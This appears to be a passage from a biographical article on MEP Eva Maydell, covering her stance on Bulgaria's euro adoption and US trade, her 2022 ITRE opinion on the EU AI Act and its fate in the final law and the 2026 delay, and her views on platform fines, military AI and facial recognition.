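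Her interviewer pointed out that many people were worried and poorly informed, and asked whether politicians had neglected to explain the euro. Maydell agreed that traditional politicians should communicate more clearly, but said this was separate from trying to change the country's course. She criticised Radev's timing and motives, which did not really answer voters who wanted a say. The legal case against a referendum was stronger, because joining the EU had committed Bulgaria to adopting the euro.

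Both convergence reports were favourable. In her report, Maydell agreed that Bulgaria met the conditions and supported its entry. The Parliament approved the report by a large majority in July 2025, and Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. Radev lost that dispute, but he has since become prime minister.

### Relations with the United States

After the 2024 election, Maydell went from vice-chair of the delegation for Japan to vice-chair of the delegation for the United States. Delegations maintain contacts with foreign parliaments, but the Commission negotiates trade agreements, so her statements on tariffs have political influence at most.

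She discussed the tariff dispute in the same bTV interview. She said trade between the US and Europe was almost balanced once services were included, despite the Trump administration's complaints about the US trade deficit. She favoured removing tariffs on all goods and buying more American gas, and said the EU was prepared to retaliate if talks failed.

Maydell disagreed with the interviewer's suggestion that Europe's real weapon was action against American technology companies. She had told the Commission that disputes with companies such as Meta should not become part of a trade war, because the companies' effects on society were too important to reduce to fines. She said the EU should aim to change how these companies build their technology and make it safer.

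## The AI Act and her positions on artificial intelligence

ITRE appointed Maydell to draft its opinion on the AI Act on 11 January 2022, nine months after the Commission proposed the law.

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk AI systems, in areas such as recruitment, education and policing, are legal under strict conditions. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, has to manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the Act mainly requires that people be told they are dealing with a machine. It adds almost no rules for most other AI.

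General-purpose AI fits this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. The Commission's proposal had no separate rules for it, so MEPs had to decide who should be responsible for a product built on someone else's model.

### Rapporteur for an opinion

IMCO and the civil liberties committee were jointly in charge of the Act. Minutes from the European Parliament (2022) list their rapporteurs as Brando Benifei, Maydell's colleague from European Movement International, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and list Maydell as rapporteur for ITRE's opinion. BTA has twice introduced her as co-rapporteur of the Act, which overstates her role.

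Maydell had more influence than a rapporteur for an ordinary opinion because ITRE was an "associated committee", a status for committees with a strong claim to part of a proposal. Under the Parliament's rules, the lead committees must accept an associated committee's amendments on matters that belong to that committee alone. The rapporteurs try to agree on shared matters, which in this case included the definition of AI.

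### Her draft of March 2022

Maydell wrote the European Parliament's *Draft opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy*, dated 3 March 2022, with four aims: more support for innovation, a clear definition of AI with realistic technical standards, wider use of AI through public trust and clearer responsibilities, and a law that would still work as the technology changed.

The Commission had defined AI as software that uses techniques from a list in an annex. Maydell preferred the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. She argued that companies should not have to work with one definition inside the EU and another outside it, and that the Commission's version risked covering ordinary software. She kept the annex but left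 out "content" from the Commission's list of what an AI system can produce, and generating content became the best-known use of AI when ChatGPT was released nine months later.

Under Maydell's simpler exemption for research, the Act would apply to a system only once it went on the market or into service, so a university could build and study a risky model without meeting the requirements for a product. The Commission had implied this, but Maydell wanted it stated in the text.

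She called regulatory sandboxes one of her biggest priorities. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Under the Commission's proposal, each country would decide whether to open one. Maydell feared this would split the single market, and proposed an EU programme in which the Commission would set up sandboxes with national authorities.

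She also wanted a European benchmarking authority that would bring together national measurement institutes to work out tests for AI systems. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but a company cannot prove that its system is accurate enough unless there is an agreed way to measure accuracy. The authority would develop the tests, while standards bodies decide what level a product must reach.

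Several other amendments made compliance easier. The Commission wanted the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which Maydell considered impossible. She asked for best efforts and proper vetting instead. Small firms could replace the standard technical documentation with an equivalent of their own if the national authority approved.

### A start-up with a CV-screening tool

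She addressed general-purpose AI in a new recital, 70a, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose. She treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose of its own. Whoever gave it a purpose would become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

Maydell's draft kept recruitment classed as a high-risk use of AI. If a start-up in Sofia built a tool that ranked job applicants' CVs using a large American company's language model, the start-up would have to assess the risk of discrimination, document the system and show that it met the Act's requirements. The American company would have to register its model in an EU database and give the start-up technical help, but only on the model's original design and without disclosing trade secrets.

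There is a good case for this division, because the start-up knows that its tool will rank applicants, while the model's developer may not. But the developer knows how it trained the model. If the model has learned from old texts to associate engineers with men, the start-up can test for the bias and try to correct it, but it cannot retrain the model or inspect the training data. Maydell saw this problem and wrote that the burden should not fall only on small firms, but her remedy depended heavily on the larger company's cooperation.

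### What the committee changed and what became law

ITRE adopted the opinion on 14 June 2022 by 61 votes to 2, with no abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Eva Maydell’s opinion report on artificial intelligence adopted in European Parliament committee* (2022). Members of the nationalist ID group voted for it alongside liberals and Maydell's own group. The table compares the main proposals in her draft with the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022) and with the Act as first adopted in 2024.

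| Her draft | ITRE's opinion | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of AI | Kept, with "content" put back | Close to the OECD's revised definition of 2023 |
| Exemption for research | Kept, with a second exemption for systems built only for science | Both kept, but testing in real-world conditions is not exempt |
| EU sandbox programme | Kept, but national authorities set up the sandboxes | No EU programme; every country must take part in at least one sandbox |
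| European benchmarking authority | Non-binding guidance from the planned European AI Board | The Commission encourages benchmarks, working with measurement bodies |
| Best efforts on data quality | Kept | Data must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" |
| Equivalent documentation for small firms | Dropped | A simplified form for small firms |
| Help and registration from developers of general-purpose AI | Dropped | Separate and much heavier duties |

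The committee also made the text stricter in places. It wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to register each use, and providers to supply security updates for a product's lifetime. It also asked companies to pay particular attention to women, children and vulnerable groups when checking their data for bias.

Maydell's clearest success is the research exemption. In *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023), published by EuroTech, a network of technical universities, she said ITRE had been the first to adopt such language. She also acknowledged that the Council had made similar changes, so the exemption would probably have survived without her. Her draft had also asked lawmakers to follow any change the OECD made to its definition of AI during the negotiations. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the final Act stays close to the new version.

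Other similarities are harder to credit to her. Her draft limited a provider's risk management to risks that the provider could reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and the Act contains almost the same sentence. ITRE had left that amendment out of its opinion, so the sentence must have entered the Act some other way.

Her EU sandbox programme did not become law in 2024. The idea returned in the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act, which included an EU-level sandbox run by the Commission's AI Office, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an article from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

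The biggest difference is on general-purpose AI. The Act gives developers of these models duties that apply however their customers use them. Developers must document the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

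In the Sofia example, the start-up is still the provider of the CV tool and responsible for it. The Act gives it a legal right to information about the model, whereas Maydell's draft offered a looser promise of help. But the Act still does not make the American company responsible for bias in the start-up's product.

By July 2023 the Parliament had added text on generative AI and foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Maydell told EuroTech that it struck the right balance. She said lawmakers should rely on general tools such as data checks, risk assessments and transparency, and not play "whack-a-mole" with each new technology. Her own draft had asked for little of this from the developers of general-purpose AI.

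### Did she want to weaken the Act?

Six days after the date on Maydell's draft, the German news service Table.Media said in the headline of its report *AI* (2022) that she wanted to weaken the requirements. Maydell described her aim as a balance between freedom and supervision.

In *The best way to regulate artificial intelligence*, published in *The Parliament Magazine* that April, Maydell (2022) welcomed the Commission's approach but said that it placed heavy demands on companies with too little help, and that this undermined the law's legitimacy. She accused some people of trying to prohibit AI through "fear mongering". In support, she cited Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked the company's internal research, who had told her that Europe needed transparency and clear guidelines more than bans.

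The headline was fair about data and paperwork. Requiring best efforts is a lower standard than requiring freedom from errors, even if nobody could have met the higher one. Maydell also wanted high-risk systems to be technically capable of keeping logs, whereas the Commission wanted them to record events automatically. She removed the allocation of tasks to workers from a recital on high-risk uses in employment.

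Some of her amendments would have tightened the AI Act, and she did not attack its structure. A provider unsure how to classify a system would have had to treat it as high-risk if it threatened health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose AI would have had to register, which the Commission had not proposed. Her approach resembled the one she took to e-Privacy in 2017, though the AI opinion caused far less conflict in committee.

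### Late guidance and the 2026 delay

Maydell ended her 2022 article by warning that the EU often writes laws and then neglects to implement them. By November 2025 she thought this was happening to the AI Act. In BTA's *Bulgaria Has Everything to Start Creating AI models for Businesses*, she said the Commission had failed to give companies enough guidance in time and that, as a result, more people believed the law was meant to stop AI in Europe, when its purpose was to create trust. She added that only two or three countries had passed the necessary national legislation, and that companies were asking every day for a delay.

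BTA reported that Maydell expected a decision to postpone part of the Act, but did not quote her calling for a delay. Her interview took place either shortly before the Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025 or while the Parliament and the Council still had to decide on the proposal.

The Parliament's own researchers later gave much the same diagnosis. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) attributed the trouble to delays in naming national authorities and in publishing standards and compliance tools. A benchmarking authority like the one Maydell proposed in 2022 might have helped companies measure accuracy, but it would not have written the missing standards.

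The amendment changed the timetable as follows. Addleshaw Goddard (2025), a law firm, set out the original dates.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products already under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Sofia start-up would therefore have 16 more months before the high-risk rules applied to its CV tool. The duties for general-purpose models had already started to apply in August 2025.

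Maydell was not a rapporteur on this amendment. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP Group, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the work, and their committees backed it by 101 votes to 9 in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The MEPs also supported extending some of the help for small firms to companies that had outgrown that category. Maydell's draft had suggested something similar for medium-sized firms four years earlier. The Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

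Critics thought the EU was solving the wrong problem. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews that the Commission's plan was deregulation almost entirely for the benefit of large technology companies. The digital rights network EDRi argued in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that the EU should have supported the law with guidance, resources and enforcement, and concluded that lawmakers should reject the delay. Although EDRi and Maydell had clashed over e-Privacy, they agreed that the guidance was inadequate.

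### Fines, platforms and technological sovereignty

In January 2026 BTA published another interview with Maydell, *Aim of EU’s Digital Regulations Not Fines but Compliance*, about how the EU enforces its digital laws. She said that fines on companies such as Meta and Google were meant to make them follow European rules, and that nobody should see the fines as a tariff, a tax or a way to collect money. She had made a similar argument during the 2025 tariff dispute.

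BTA asked what would stop politicians from using the Digital Services Act to pressure platforms. Maydell answered that Bulgaria is too small a market for special treatment, so platforms apply the common European model there and no Bulgarian government can pressure them. This is a reasonable answer about national governments, but it does not cover pressure from the Commission, which supervises the largest platforms and is itself a political body.

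She gave an example from the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when the removal of posts critical of Russia angered many Bulgarians. She and her team met Meta representatives several times, and the company then held events in Sofia to explain how it moderates content.

Maydell does not believe that laws and fines alone can give Europe technological sovereignty, or control over the technology it depends on. She told BTA that full sovereignty was hard to imagine even for Europe as a whole, which cannot make all the chips it needs or build AI models on the scale of ChatGPT. She did not think this was necessarily a problem. She said Europe should find its own model of development, and that the priority was to modernise its traditional industries.

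This fits her statement in November that Bulgaria could make AI models to help individual businesses become more efficient. Many such uses would fall into the Act's lower-risk categories and face few requirements. Her strategy leaves open what happens if the foreign companies behind the largest models raise their prices or cut off access, a risk that matters more as European industry comes to depend on these models.

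### Severe risks, military use and facial recognition

In March 2023 Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. When EuroTech asked Maydell about it that July, she said she sympathised with some of the concerns but found the letter "too alarmist". She asked who would enforce a pause and how, and preferred measures that reduce risk while development continues. She agreed with the letter that society needed to think harder about AI, and said the technology could "massively transform society as we know it".

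Her answer addressed whether a pause was wise, but she did not say how likely she thought a catastrophe was, or what should happen if measures to reduce the risk failed. In a spring 2024 interview with Kazakova for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, *AI could be a game changer for strengthening Europe’s security*, she said lawmakers had deliberately left room to amend the Act if AI's systemic risks needed clearer rules. Her concerns in the November 2025 interview were more immediate. She thought ChatGPT posed less danger than children's uncontrolled use of social media and generative AI, although ChatGPT is itself generative AI. She expected teachers to change how they teach and assess pupils, as they did when pocket calculators arrived, but on a much larger scale.

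Maydell supports military AI under certain conditions. She told Kazakova that it could greatly strengthen Europe's defences, and pointed to the war in Ukraine as a reason to develop it. She said that more powerful weapons need stricter control, including independent oversight, ethical standards and respect for proportionality and necessity. The AI Act could not impose these controls, because it does not cover systems used only for military purposes. She did not say which law should impose them, or whether a human must approve each use of force.

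Maydell told BTA in January 2026 that Iran uses AI facial recognition to track whether women cover their hair, even while driving, and punishes those who do not. She said the EU, by contrast, strictly limits the technology because personal freedom is a core part of European identity.

In June 2023 Maydell's group, the EPP, proposed exceptions to a ban on live facial recognition in public places that would have given police more freedom to use it. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the group, defended the exceptions to Agence Europe as suitable for "very targeted situations". The Parliament voted for a ban without these exceptions, but the final Act allows some, for example to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack. In her 2026 remarks, Maydell described the final law accurately but did not indicate whether she had supported her group's amendments.
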